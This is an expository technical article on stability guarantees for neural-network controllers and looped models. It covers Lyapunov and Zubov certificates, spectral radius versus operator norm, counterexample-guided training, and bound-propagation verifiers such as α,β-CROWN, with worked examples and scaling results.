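# Stability guarantees for neural controllers and for models applied repeatedly to their own output

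## What does it mean for a controller or a repeated computation to be stable?

Control theory studies how to make a system behave as its designer wants, usually by measuring the system and acting on the measurement. A thermostat does this for a room and an autopilot for an aircraft. Engineers call the system under control the plant, and the device or program that acts on it the controller. A basic requirement is stability, which means that the system returns to the state the designer chose after a gust, a push or a poor start. For many systems, engineers can prove that this will happen from every starting state in some region, including states that nobody tried in a simulation.

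Engineers now train neural networks to control robots, drones and other systems. Some recent models also apply one computation repeatedly to its own output. For example, a looped model applies one block of layers repeatedly to a hidden state (the numbers that hold its work in progress) before it gives an answer, and a language model can keep redrafting its own text. For both controllers and repeated computations, we want to know where the process ends up if it runs for a long time.

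### One map for both cases

A single formula covers the plant and the model:

x(t+1) = f(x(t)).

Here t counts steps, and x is the state, a list of numbers describing everything about the system that affects what happens next. The rule f turns the current state into the next one.

A plant has an input as well as a state, but combining it with a controller gives a system of the form x(t+1) = f(x(t)). Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, write the plant as x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t)), where u is the control input, such as the torque of a motor. The controller is a network π that computes u from x. Substituting π(x) for u gives the closed loop, f(x) = F(x, π(x)), which depends only on the state. In their simplest example, the plant is x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1u(t) and the controller is u = −x, so the closed loop is x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) and the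 state shrinks by a tenth at every step. Often the controller receives only a sensor reading and must estimate the state. Yang and colleagues then add the estimation error to the numbers in x, and the closed loop keeps the same form.

We can find the square root of 2 by starting from any positive number x and repeatedly replacing it with ½(x + 2/x). Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.41422, after which the digits hardly change. Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, defines a looped network as a dynamical system of the same type. Many looped networks also receive the original input at every step. That input stays the same throughout the computation, so each input has its own map f.

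The theory fits text less well. If the state is a draft, a draft that the model returns unchanged is still a fixed point. But a model that samples its words at random has no single next state, and the tools below that rely on small changes and derivatives don't apply, because the smallest possible change to a draft is a different word.

### Equilibrium, stability and the region of attraction

An equilibrium, usually called a fixed point for repeated computations, is a state x* that the dynamics leave unchanged, so f(x*) = x*. Mathematicians often measure the state relative to x*, which puts the equilibrium at 0 without loss of generality. A trained neural controller rarely outputs exactly the input needed to hold the system at the goal, so the goal may not be an equilibrium. Yang and colleagues subtract the network's output at the goal from its output at each state and add the correct input,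 which makes the goal an equilibrium whatever the weights are.

A pendulum has two equilibria, hanging straight down and standing exactly upright. Without a controller, only the hanging one is stable, because a slight push makes an upright pendulum fall. *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) defines stability for an equilibrium at 0. The equilibrium is stable if for every distance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that every trajectory starting within δ of 0 stays within ε of 0 forever. It is asymptotically stable if it is stable and every trajectory starting close enough to 0 also converges to 0.

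Stability requires more than convergence. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, gives a system in the plane in which every trajectory, except the one that stays at the origin, converges to the same point on the unit circle. A trajectory that starts just to one side of that point moves away from it, travels around the circle, and approaches it from the other side. The point is unstable even though all these trajectories converge to it, because an arbitrarily small push can send the state all the way around the circle.

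The region of attraction is the set of all starting points from which the system converges to the equilibrium. If it is the whole space, the equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable. In the square-root computation, the region of attraction of √2 is the positive numbers. Negative starting points converge to −√2, and the computation breaks down at 0. The size of this region often matters more in practice than whether the equilibrium is stable, since a drone that recovers only from a tilt of a hundredth of a degree is useless.

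### Lyapunov's theorem

One cannot check convergence by running a system from every starting state. In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way around this, based on the idea of energy. Tedrake's MIT course notes, *Underactuated Robotics* (2024), work through the example of a pendulum with friction. The pendulum's motion has no convenient formula, but its total energy is easy to write down. That energy changes at a rate of −b times the square of the angular velocity, where b is the friction coefficient. The energy therefore never rises, so one can conclude that the pendulum must end at rest without computing its motion.

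Lyapunov's step was to let any suitable function play the part of energy. In discrete time, suppose that f is continuous and f(0) = 0, and that on some region D around 0 there is a continuous function V with

- V(0) = 0 and V(x) > 0 for every other x in D,
- V(f(x)) − V(x) < 0 for every x in D other than 0.

Then 0 is asymptotically stable, and V is a Lyapunov function. If V only fails to rise, so that the difference is at most zero, the theorem still gives stability but no longer convergence. (Bof and colleagues ask slightly more of f than continuity, which excludes few systems of interest.)

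The proof starts with a small ball of radius ε around 0, inside D. Because f is continuous, there is a smaller radius r such that one step from inside the ball of radius r lands inside the ball of radius ε. V is positive in the shell between the two balls, so it has a positive minimum m there. If the state starts inside the smaller ball and close enough to 0 that V is below m, then one step later it lies inside the larger ball with V still below m. It therefore cannot be in the shell and must be in the smaller ball. The same argument works at every later step, which proves stability. The proof needs the shell because a state in discrete time can jump across a boundary without landing on it, a point that Bof and colleagues pass over in their proof.

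The state converges to 0 because V does. V falls at each step and cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit c. If c were positive, the state would stay in a set bounded away from 0, where V drops by at least some fixed γ > 0 per step. V would then eventually become negative, which is impossible, so c is 0.

In continuous time the system is dx/dt = f(x), and an equilibrium is a state where f(x) = 0. Instead of falling at each step, V must have a negative rate of change, given by the dot product of its gradient with f(x), everywhere in D except at 0. The proof is the same but a little easier, since a continuous trajectory has to cross a region's boundary to leave it. The pendulum's energy does not quite meet the condition, because its rate of change is zero at the top of each swing, where the velocity is momentarily zero. An extension called LaSalle's theorem covers this case. It shows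 that the state converges to the largest set in which it could remain forever without V falling, and the top of a swing is not in that set because the pendulum cannot remain there.

A Lyapunov function can also show that a set of states lies inside the region of attraction. If the set of states with V(x) below some level ρ is bounded, and V falls throughout it, then a trajectory that starts in the set cannot leave it and must converge. Discrete time again needs a precaution, because a computer usually checks V only inside some box. Suppose V(x) = x₁² + 0.01x₂², the box runs from −1 to 1 in both coordinates, and one step carries the state from (1, 0) to (0, 5). V has fallen from 1 to 0.25, but the state is now far outside the region the computer checked. Yang and colleagues therefore require the next state to lie in the box too. They also require V to fall by at least a fixed fraction κ at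 each step, because plain asymptotic stability doesn't limit how long convergence takes. With κ = 0.1, V is below a thousandth of its starting value after 66 steps.

A certificate is a function or inequality that proves stability once somebody has checked it. Kellett (2015), in *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method*, notes that using a Lyapunov function V as the certificate avoids solving the equations of motion but requires finding V. For systems described by differential equations, mathematicians had largely shown by the end of the 1950s that stable equilibria have Lyapunov functions, but finding one can be hard. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification…*, point out that deciding asymptotic stability is in general NP-hard even when the network in the loop has a single neuron, which means that no known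 method is fast on every case. Methods for neural controllers search for V by training and optimisation and then check it by computer.

### What linearisation gives, and where it stops

Testing stability close to an equilibrium takes less computation. Near an equilibrium at 0, f(x) = Ax + g(x), where A is the Jacobian of f at 0, the matrix of partial derivatives that describes how a small change in the state changes the next state. The remainder g(x) becomes negligible relative to x as x approaches 0. For the linear part alone, the state after t steps is Aᵗx(0), and whether it shrinks or grows depends on the eigenvalues of A, the factors by which A scales its eigenvectors. The largest absolute value among the eigenvalues is the spectral radius. If it is below 1, Aᵗ approaches 0 as t grows.

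This result also holds for f itself. A spectral radius below 1 makes the equilibrium asymptotically stable, and one above 1 makes it unstable. At exactly 1 the test is inconclusive. For example, x − x³ and x + x³ both have slope 1 at 0, but nonzero starting points near 0 converge to 0 under the first map and move away from it under the second. In continuous time, the condition for asymptotic stability is instead that every eigenvalue has a negative real part.

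The size of the region of attraction depends on g, and A contains no information about g. In Tedrake's example, dx/dt = −x + αx³ with α positive, the linearisation at 0 is the stable system dx/dt = −x for every α. With V = ½x², the rate of change of V is −x² + αx⁴, which is negative exactly when 0 < |x| < 1/√α. Trajectories that start farther from 0 than 1/√α diverge. The region of attraction therefore reaches from −1 to 1 at α = 1, but only from −0.01 to 0.01 at α = 10,000, although the eigenvalue is −1 in both cases. Similarly, the discrete map x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + αx(t)³ has slope 0.5 at 0 for every α, but its region of attraction ends at |x| = 1/√(2α).

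### Spectral radius and operator norm

The spectral radius sets the long-run rate. It does not bound a single step, and papers on looped models often turn on this difference. A small matrix is enough to show it:

A = [[0.5, 1], [0, 0.5]].

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so the spectral radius is 0.5 and every disturbance dies out. The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector in one step. For A it is (1 + √2)/2, about 1.21. The cause is the 1 in the upper corner, which feeds the second coordinate into the first. Begin with a disturbance in the second coordinate only:

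| Step | State | Length | V(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 4.30 |
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 1.12 | 3.30 |
| 2 | (1, 0.25) | 1.03 | 2.05 |
| 3 | (0.75, 0.125) | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| 4 | (0.5, 0.0625) | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The length rises and is still above its starting value after two steps. From the third step on, it is below that value for every starting disturbance, because the operator norm of A³ is about 0.77.

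Length is therefore no Lyapunov function for this system. The last column is one, and there is a recipe for it. Try V(x) = xᵀPx with a symmetric matrix P, where the raised T swaps rows and columns. One step changes V by xᵀ(AᵀPA − P)x, so V falls everywhere if P is positive definite (meaning that xᵀPx > 0 for every nonzero x) and

AᵀPA − P = −I,

where I is the identity matrix. This is the discrete Lyapunov equation with the simplest right-hand side. Bof and colleagues prove that it has a unique positive definite solution whenever the spectral radius of A is below 1. Write P = [[a, b], [b, c]] and multiply out. The upper left entry gives 0.25a − a = −1, so a = 4/3. The off-diagonal entry gives 0.5a + 0.25b − b = 0, so b = 8/9. The lower right entry gives a + b + 0.25c − c = −1, so c = 116/27. Hence

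V(x) = (4/3)x₁² + (16/9)x₁x₂ + (116/27)x₂².

At each step, V drops by exactly the squared length of the current state, even when the next state is longer. In the table, it drops by 1.00 in the first step and by 1.25 in the second. This is because the solution can also be written as P = I + AᵀA + (Aᵀ)²A² + …, which makes V(x) the sum of the squared lengths of the current state and all later ones. Each step removes the first term of that sum. V is large at (0, 1) because it already includes the growth that follows.

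The operator norm can also be used to prove contraction. Davydov and Bullo (2024), in *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning*, call a map contracting if, under some metric, each step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most a fixed factor ℓ < 1. After t steps, the distance between any two trajectories is therefore at most ℓᵗ times their initial distance. Stefan Banach's 1922 theorem guarantees that the map has exactly one fixed point and that every trajectory converges to it, so there is no need to search for the region of attraction, which is the whole space.

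A is not a contraction in ordinary length, but the definition of contraction allows other measures of distance. Davydov and Bullo give the condition for the distance that P defines, √(xᵀPx). The map contracts by a factor ℓ in this distance exactly when ℓ²P − AᵀPA has no negative eigenvalue. The P just found meets this condition with ℓ of about 0.88, so the same matrix gives both a Lyapunov function and a distance in which the map contracts. If the measure of distance is fixed, a norm below 1 is a stronger condition than a spectral radius below 1, as the textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) notes for maps of the form Ax + b.

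The extra requirement is useful when f is nonlinear, because the Jacobian then varies from place to place and a different matrix applies at each step of a trajectory. If each matrix has an operator norm below 1 in the same measure of distance, so does their product. Spectral radii don't give this guarantee. For example, A and its transpose Aᵀ both have spectral radius 0.5, yet applying them in turn can multiply a disturbance by about 1.46 every two steps, so that it grows without limit. A spectral radius below 1 is therefore informative at a fixed point, where the same matrix applies at every step, but much less so along the trajectory leading to it.

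The two numbers also differ in neural networks. In *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, Buehlmaier (2026) measured both at the fixed points of small looped transformers (the kind of network behind language models) with random weights. In one setting the operator norm averaged 1.88 and the spectral radius 0.84, so these fixed points were stable even though a disturbance could nearly double in one step. *Parcae* (2026), on looped language models, states its stability condition with eigenvalues but calls the quantity the spectral norm, which is normally another name for the operator norm. The two numbers agree in that case because the matrix is diagonal.

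### Four claims that "stable" can stand for

People use the word "stable" for at least four different claims about a system, and a proof of one can leave the others open.

The weakest form of stability is that the state stays bounded. A bounded state need not settle. For example, the map x(t+1) = −x(t) alternates forever between two values. To prove boundedness, it is enough to find a bounded set that the system cannot leave. For many networks, the architecture guarantees such a set because normalisation layers rescale the numbers at every step. Buehlmaier's networks were all bounded in this way, but a minority had still not settled after 20,000 iterations.

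A stronger claim is that the state converges, though not necessarily to the intended value. A controller meant to hold a pendulum upright may let it come to rest hanging down, and the square-root computation started at −1 converges quickly and smoothly to −√2 rather than √2.

A proof that the state converges to the intended state has to specify that state. A Lyapunov function specifies it as the point where the function is zero, and the guarantee covers only starting states within the certified region. A contraction converges to a single fixed point from any starting state, but someone must still show that this point is the intended one. Labovich observes that it is trivial to build a looped model that always converges by making it a contraction, but that the result is useless if the map does not depend on its input, because every question then gets the same answer.

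The last claim is that the output is correct, which the dynamics alone cannot establish. The theorem takes x* as given. If someone wants the square root of 3 but enters 2 into the formula, the computation is still fast and provably stable, but it converges to the wrong number. In a looped model, the readout, the final stage that turns the hidden state into an answer, can also decode a settled state wrongly. Labovich therefore counts a run as successful only if it reaches a correct fixed point. A correct output doesn't always require convergence either, since a program may read off its answer after ten steps and stop. One of Buehlmaier's trained models answered correctly only within a few iterations of the depth used in training, and it no longer gave the correct answer when left to run on to its stable fixed point.

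## How is a Lyapunov function for a neural controller found and proved?

To find a Lyapunov function V for a neural controller, engineers usually give V adjustable parameters of its own, often by making it a second neural network, and train it together with the controller. In discrete time, the aim is to make the quantity

F(x) = V(f(x)) − (1 − κ)V(x)

zero or negative, where f is the closed loop and κ is the fraction by which V must fall at each step. A training program draws sample states, adds up the positive values of F, and adjusts the parameters until this sum, the training loss, is close to zero.

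### Why a low training loss proves nothing

A loss of zero shows that V falls at the sampled states, but the theorem requires V to fall at every state in a continuous region. If the closed loop has a second, unwanted equilibrium, the system stops there, so V stays constant and F equals κV, which is positive. F is continuous, so it is also positive in a small neighborhood of that state. If the neighborhood is a hundredth as wide as the region in each of six dimensions, it fills a trillionth of the region's volume, and a million random samples have about one chance in a million of hitting it.

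Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, found that random sampling can miss problems that a deliberate search finds. They trained controllers for a cart that balances a pole and for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. After the first of two training stages, all the controllers passed a test by simulation from random starting states, but none passed a test that searched deliberately for states where V rises. Such a state shows that this particular V does not prove that the controller works, though the controller may still work.

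Proving that V meets the Lyapunov conditions at every state is hard in general. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hyperlyve* that checking whether V is positive is co-NP-complete when V is built from ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. Checking whether V falls is also co-NP-complete. Anyone can quickly confirm that a given state violates one of these conditions, but no known method can always quickly prove that no such state exists.

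### Training against counterexamples

The usual training method, counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, alternates between fitting V and the controller to a set of states and searching for new states where the Lyapunov conditions fail.

The first step is to choose formulas for the controller and V that satisfy some of the conditions whatever the weights are. The previous section described the correction that makes the goal x* an equilibrium, a detail that the published code of some early methods got wrong. V needs similar care. A ReLU network φ is a patchwork of linear pieces, and x* most likely lies inside one of them. The difference φ(x) − φ(x*) is zero at the goal, as it should be, but it is also linear nearby and therefore negative on one side. Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, added a cone-shaped term to lift it, which makes V positive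 close to the goal if the cone is steep enough. Yang and colleagues also took the absolute value of the difference:

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁.

Here R is a trainable matrix, ε is a small positive number, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. This V is zero at x* and positive everywhere else for any weights, so only its decrease remains to be proved. The simpler quadratic function used for the quadrotors, (x − x*)ᵀ(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*), has the same property.

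Next, the program trains both functions on sampled states and looks for counterexamples. It can search with little computation by using projected gradient descent, which starts from many random states, repeatedly moves each one in the direction that increases the violation, and returns any state that leaves the region to the region's edge. The program adds the violating states to the training set, retrains, and searches again. When the search finds no more violations, a verifier tries to prove the inequality for the whole region.

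In every round, Dai and colleagues ran an exact verifier that returned the worst violation anywhere in the region. Yang and colleagues found that the gradient search was enough to guide training, so the computationally demanding verifier had to run only afterwards. They also penalised large weights, because networks whose outputs change less abruptly are easier to verify. A search that finds no violation still doesn't prove that none exists. For a twelve-dimensional quadrotor, Li and colleagues often found new counterexamples by searching for longer, even after prolonged training.

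### A certified region with V as part of its boundary

Early methods required V to fall throughout a box B around the goal, then certified the largest sublevel set of V (a set of the form V(x) < ρ) that fits inside B. This requirement is too strict because some states in the box may lie outside the true region of attraction, and no V can fall along a trajectory that never converges. When Yang and colleagues tried this approach on a quadrotor, their search found counterexamples throughout training.

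They instead certify the set S of states that lie in B and have V(x) < ρ, even when the sublevel set sticks out of the box. Their theorem asks that every x in B meet at least one of two conditions:

- F(x) ≤ 0 and the next state f(x) is also in B, or
- V(x) ≥ ρ.

Because of the second condition, the first need not hold outside S. If a trajectory starts in S, the first condition ensures that it stays inside the box and that V shrinks by at least the fraction κ at each step, so the trajectory never leaves S.

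Their example is the closed loop x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) from the previous section, taken in two dimensions with V(x) = xᵀx and κ = 0.1. V shrinks by a factor of 0.81 at each step, and states that start in the square [−1, 1]² stay there. The new condition certifies the whole square, which has area 4, while the older method certifies only the largest disc inside it, which has area 3.14. The difference grows quickly with dimension. In eight dimensions, the largest ball inside the corresponding cube fills only 1.6% of it.

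The training loss likewise ignores states with V(x) ≥ ρ. That alone would reward a tiny S, so Yang and colleagues also pick states they want S to contain and penalise the networks when V exceeds ρ there. After training, they use bisection to find the largest ρ that passes verification, rerunning the verifier for each value.

The same theorem covers controllers that cannot see the full state. Suppose the sensor reading is y = h(x). An observer, which is a program that estimates the state, keeps an estimate x̂ and updates it by

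x̂(t+1) = f(x̂, u) + φ_obs(x̂, y − h(x̂)) − φ_obs(x̂, 0),

where f is now the plant with its input u, and φ_obs is a trained network. The first term predicts the next state from the current estimate. The other two correct the prediction when the actual reading y differs from the expected reading h(x̂). If the estimate is exact, they cancel and the next estimate is exact too. V must then fall as a function of both the state and the estimation error, which doubles the number of dimensions. Yang and colleagues certified a pendulum whose controller receives only the angle, and a planar quadrotor that measures distances along six laser rays. The proof assumes that the starting state is the only thing uncertain, so it does not cover sensor noise.

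### Zubov's equation

An ordinary Lyapunov function gives a set inside the region of attraction, but no indication of how much it misses. The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Zubov found a stricter condition that fixes the region exactly. Li and colleagues built their training method for continuous-time systems dx/dt = f(x) on it. In the version they use, a function W is zero at the equilibrium, lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in a region, approaches 1 at the region's edge, and satisfies

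∇W(x)·f(x) = −a(1 − W(x))(1 + W(x))‖x‖ᵖ,

where a and p are positive constants. The left side is the rate at which W changes along a trajectory. If such a W exists, the region is the whole region of attraction.

One can construct W from the system's trajectories. To compute W(x), one integrates ‖x(t)‖ᵖ over all future time along the trajectory starting at x, multiplies the result by a, and takes the hyperbolic tangent, which maps the range from 0 to infinity onto the range from 0 to 1. W(x) is below 1 if the trajectory converges quickly enough for the integral to be finite, and equals 1 if the trajectory never converges, since the integral is then infinite.

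For the earlier example dx/dt = −x + x³, the integral can be done by hand. With a = 1 and p = 2, the total is −½ ln(1 − x²), and its hyperbolic tangent is

W(x) = x²/(2 − x²).

This reaches 1 exactly at x = ±1, where the region of attraction ends.

For larger systems there is no such formula, so Li and colleagues train a network V to approximate W. Simulating each trajectory until it converges would be slow, so they simulate only a few hundredths of a second and use V's value at the end point to estimate the rest of the total. A second part of the loss measures how far V is from satisfying Zubov's equation. The trained network satisfies the equation only approximately, so Zubov's theorem gives no guarantee, and the proof has to come from a separate check of V after training.

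The approximation also helps choose the training states. For the cart and pole, the region of attraction filled less than 1% of the final training box, so almost every random sample fell outside it. Training only on states outside the region tends to shrink the estimated region towards the equilibrium, but using only states inside it does not push the estimate to grow. Li and colleagues therefore use gradient steps to move one batch of states into the current estimate, where V is below some level near 1, and another batch to where V is as close to 1 as possible.

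The program also periodically simulates trajectories that start inside the estimate, keeps those that converge, and enlarges the training box to include the farthest points they reached. For a mass on a line pushed by a limited force, the box grew from ±1 in both position and velocity to ±27.6 in position and ±9.6 in velocity.

A shorter stage of counterexample training follows. Both stages mattered in the experiments on the cart and the planar quadrotor. No controller passed even the simulation test when the first stage used random sampling or when counterexample training was used alone. This supports the claim in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial from the same group, that counterexample training typically needs a specially designed starting point.

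### How a verifier covers every state

Early work used satisfiability solvers. These take a formula describing a counterexample, such as "x is in the box and F(x) > 0", and either show that no x satisfies it or return an x that might. According to Dai and colleagues, *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) used such a solver to verify neural Lyapunov functions for linear controllers of simple nonlinear systems. These solvers accept many kinds of function, but Yang and colleagues note that they perform poorly once the controller, the plant and V are nested inside one another.

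Dai and colleagues used mixed-integer programming, which is optimisation over variables of which some must be whole numbers. If the input z of a ReLU unit lies between l < 0 and h > 0, its output w satisfies

w ≥ 0, w ≥ z, w ≤ hβ, w ≤ z − l(1 − β),

where β is 0 or 1. Setting β = 1 forces w = z, and setting β = 0 forces w = 0. With one such β for each unit, a standard solver can find the largest violation exactly, and if the maximum is zero, the inequality holds throughout the box. Everything must be piecewise linear, however, including the plant. Dai and colleagues used a neural network in place of the plant's equations, and their proof is about that network.

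Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. It computes an upper bound on F over a box. If the bound is negative or zero, the whole box is verified. Otherwise, the verifier cuts the box in two and repeats the test on each half.

For example, the plant x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t) drifts away from 0 without control. The controller u = −0.6 ReLU(x) + 0.6 ReLU(−x) equals −0.6x, so the closed loop is x(t+1) = 0.5x(t). The Lyapunov function V(x) = |x| therefore halves at every step, though to prove stability here it is enough to show that V decreases whenever x ≠ 0.

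The crudest method, interval propagation, replaces each quantity with its range. For x between 0.5 and 1, 1.1x lies between 0.55 and 1.1, and u lies between −0.6 and −0.3, so the next state lies between −0.05 and 0.8. V is at most 0.8 at the next state and at least 0.5 at the current one, so the method cannot rule out that V rises by up to 0.3. The error comes from adding 1.1x at x = 1 to u at x = 0.5, although x cannot be both at once.

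On an interval from l to h, with l positive, the same calculation bounds the change in V by 1.1h − 1.6l. This is negative only if h/l is below 16/11, or about 1.45. The interval from 0.5 to 1 has a ratio of 2, so the verifier must split it:

| Interval | Bound on the change in V | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| [0.5, 1] | +0.3 | split |
| [0.75, 1] | −0.1 | none |
| [0.5, 0.75] | +0.025 | split |
| [0.5, 0.625] | −0.1125 | none |
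| [0.625, 0.75] | −0.175 | none |

The intervals have to get shorter towards 0. Even with the best choice of cuts, it takes 13 intervals to get from 1 down to 0.01 and 25 to get down to 0.0001. No finite number of intervals reaches 0, because the bound on an interval from 0 to h is +1.1h, which is positive however small h is.

The verifier α,β-CROWN, used by Yang and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, computes bounds in a better way. It works backwards from the output, writing each quantity as a linear function of the layer before, until only x is left. On the interval from 0.5 to 1, ReLU(x) is x and ReLU(−x) is 0, so the next state is 1.1x − 0.6x = 0.5x. The change in V is then −0.5x, which is at most −0.25, so one pass proves the case that interval propagation had to split into three.

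This calculation is exact because neither ReLU unit changes sign on the interval. If a unit's input z can lie on either side of zero, between l and h, the verifier encloses the output between two lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l).

Any α from 0 to 1 is valid, and the verifier can tune it to tighten the final bound. The gap between the lines causes error that accumulates over many units. Cutting the box into smaller boxes shrinks the gap, and removes it for any unit whose input no longer changes sign.

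The tutorial by Li and colleagues describes the full branch-and-bound procedure. The program first runs a gradient search for a counterexample and tries to bound the whole box at once. If neither succeeds, it splits the box, usually along the coordinate that loosens the bound most, and processes thousands of pieces in parallel on a graphics processor. For Yang and colleagues' theorem, a piece passes when the bounds prove that either condition holds throughout it. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a second kind of split, which fixes the sign of one unit's input instead of cutting the box. With either kind, the proof is complete when every piece has passed, and a single counterexample refutes the claim. If time runs out first, the result is inconclusive.

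Other verifiers replace parts of this scheme. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) also uses branch-and-bound but computes its bounds from Taylor expansions and a limit on how fast the derivatives can change. Yarbrough and colleagues first split a ReLU network V into its linear pieces. On each piece, V is positive everywhere if it is positive at the corners, and its gradient is constant, so the closed loop is the only nonlinear function left to bound. Their tests do not check that trajectories stay in the chosen box. In one of their examples, dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂ on a box from −10 to 10, a trajectory starting at the corner (10, 10) leaves the box immediately. The tests therefore certify sublevel sets that fit inside the box, not the whole box.

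These checks are now routine enough to serve as a benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes problems in which a verifier must prove stability on random rings c₁ < V(x) < c₂ around the equilibrium of a quadrotor with a neural controller.

The bounds can also improve training. α,β-CROWN computes them with differentiable operations, so training can lower the worst-case bound on each small box instead of the violation at individual samples. This is called certified training. According to the tutorial, it produced a planar quadrotor controller that took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples.

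### The neighbourhood of the equilibrium

The difficulty at 0 remains even with better bounds. In the hand example, on an interval from −h to h, the inputs to both of the controller's ReLU units change sign, and the best linear bound on the change in V is still +0.5h. Shrinking the interval doesn't help, because the true decrease shrinks in proportion. Splitting the interval exactly at 0 would help here, since the change is exactly −0.5|x| on each side. Yang and colleagues changed the splitting rule of α,β-CROWN to favour splits at the equilibrium. With several dimensions and curved functions, such as the sine in a pendulum's equations, some error in the bounds usually remains. Rounding error also matters once the true margin is tiny.

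Verifiers therefore usually leave out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. Li and colleagues report that Yang and colleagues left out a rectangle, and they argue for leaving out a sublevel set of V instead. The formula Li and colleagues use for V also does not guarantee that V is exactly zero at the equilibrium. If the minimum of V lies slightly to one side of the equilibrium, V must rise at the end of a trajectory's approach to the equilibrium.

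Li and colleagues choose two levels, c₁ < c₂, and verify that

- V falls wherever it lies between c₁ and c₂ inside the box, and
- the velocity points inwards on every part of the box's boundary where V is at most c₂.

A trajectory that starts with V at most c₂ then cannot leave through the side of the box or cross the level c₂ from below. The same reasoning holds at c₁, so a trajectory that enters the inner set never leaves it. Leaving out a rectangle instead would not guarantee this.

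The 2025 paper also concludes that every trajectory enters the inner set in finite time. Its stated condition is slightly too weak for this, because V could fall ever more slowly and approach c₁ without reaching it. The later tutorial requires V to fall at a rate of at least κV, which guarantees that V reaches c₁ within ln(c₂/c₁)/κ, or about 4.6/κ when c₁ = 0.01 and c₂ = 0.99.

The two levels also remove the need for repeated bisection runs. When the verifier finds a counterexample, it raises c₁ or lowers c₂ just enough to exclude it. The pieces that have already passed remain valid because the new condition covers fewer states.

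In the seven cases where Li and colleagues verified the full condition, the inner set took up at most 0.08% of the estimated region of attraction. Other tools leave out a neighbourhood of fixed radius. Yarbrough and colleagues give this radius as about 0.01 for LyZNet and 0.0001 for Fossil, and use 0.000001 in their own tool.

The proof shows only that the state reaches the neighbourhood it leaves out around the equilibrium, whatever the size of that neighbourhood. Proving convergence to the equilibrium itself needs a second certificate, such as a quadratic Lyapunov function obtained from the linearisation, and the region that it certifies must contain the whole neighbourhood.

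## For how large a system has stability been proved?

By late 2026, published proofs for neural controllers had reached systems with about eight state variables, and those proofs covered only small regions around the equilibrium. Simulations go further, and papers often report both kinds of result side by side. Li and colleagues distinguish three grades of evidence:

- Formal proof: a verifier shows that the conditions on V hold at every state in the region, apart from a small core around the equilibrium.
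- Counterexample search: a gradient search from many starting points looks for a state that violates the conditions and finds none.
- Simulation: trajectories from random starting states in the region all converge.

A formal proof implies the other two. Simulation tests only the controller, so it can succeed even when V is not a valid certificate. For example, after the first training stage, the cart-and-pole controllers from the previous section had 100% success in simulation and none in the search or the proof. After both stages, they scored 100% on all three.

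### From two state variables to twelve

Li and colleagues ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on continuous-time systems of increasing size and compared it with dReal, a satisfiability solver that many earlier papers used.

| System | State variables | Strongest evidence | α,β-CROWN | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four simple systems, two of them with two control limits each | 2 | proof | 3.0 to 3.9 s | 114 to 39,265 s |
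| Cart and pole | 4 | proof | 76,443 s | no answer |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | search, plus a proof that trajectories never leave one set | 209,504 s | – |
| Planar aircraft and ducted fan | 6 | search | – | – |
| Quadrotor in three-dimensional space | 12 | simulation | – | – |

Going from two variables to four raised the computing time from four seconds to 21 hours. For the planar quadrotor, 58 hours of computing gave a weaker result. The verifier showed that V falls wherever it lies between 0.2 and 0.20001. No trajectory can cross this thin shell outwards, so the drone never leaves the set where V is at most 0.2. The proof does not establish whether the drone approaches the equilibrium.

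For the twelve-dimensional quadrotor, more than a million simulated trajectories all converged. If the starting states were a uniform random sample of the region, this gives 95% confidence that fewer than about three in a million starting states fail to converge. The simulations don't show where those failures might be, and longer searches still found states where V rises.

The new training method also produced much larger regions than earlier methods. The proved region for the cart and pole had about 330 times the volume of the best earlier one, and those for the pendulum and for a vehicle following a path were roughly four to six times as large. The largest gain was a factor of about 150,000 for the planar quadrotor, but that region has not been proved; a search only found no counterexamples. Volume also exaggerates differences in high dimensions, so a factor of 150,000 in six dimensions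 is about 7.3 in each direction.

### Why the cost climbs

For a verifier that cuts the region into boxes, the worst-case number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables. With ten intervals per variable, two variables give 100 boxes, six give a million and twelve give a trillion. Actual counts vary because verifiers can use larger boxes where the bounds are easy to prove.

In continuous time, the bounds also get looser as the number of state variables, n, grows. The verifier has to bound ∇V(x)·f(x), which is a sum of n products, one for each state variable. If V(x) = ½‖x‖² and dx/dt = −x, each product is xᵢ·(−xᵢ), which is never positive. But if the verifier treats the two factors as separate quantities between −h and h, it must allow for each product to be as large as h², and the sum as large as nh². A linear upper bound on each product doesn't help, because the product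 equals h² when both factors are h and when both are −h, so the bound must be at least h² halfway between those points, where both factors are zero.

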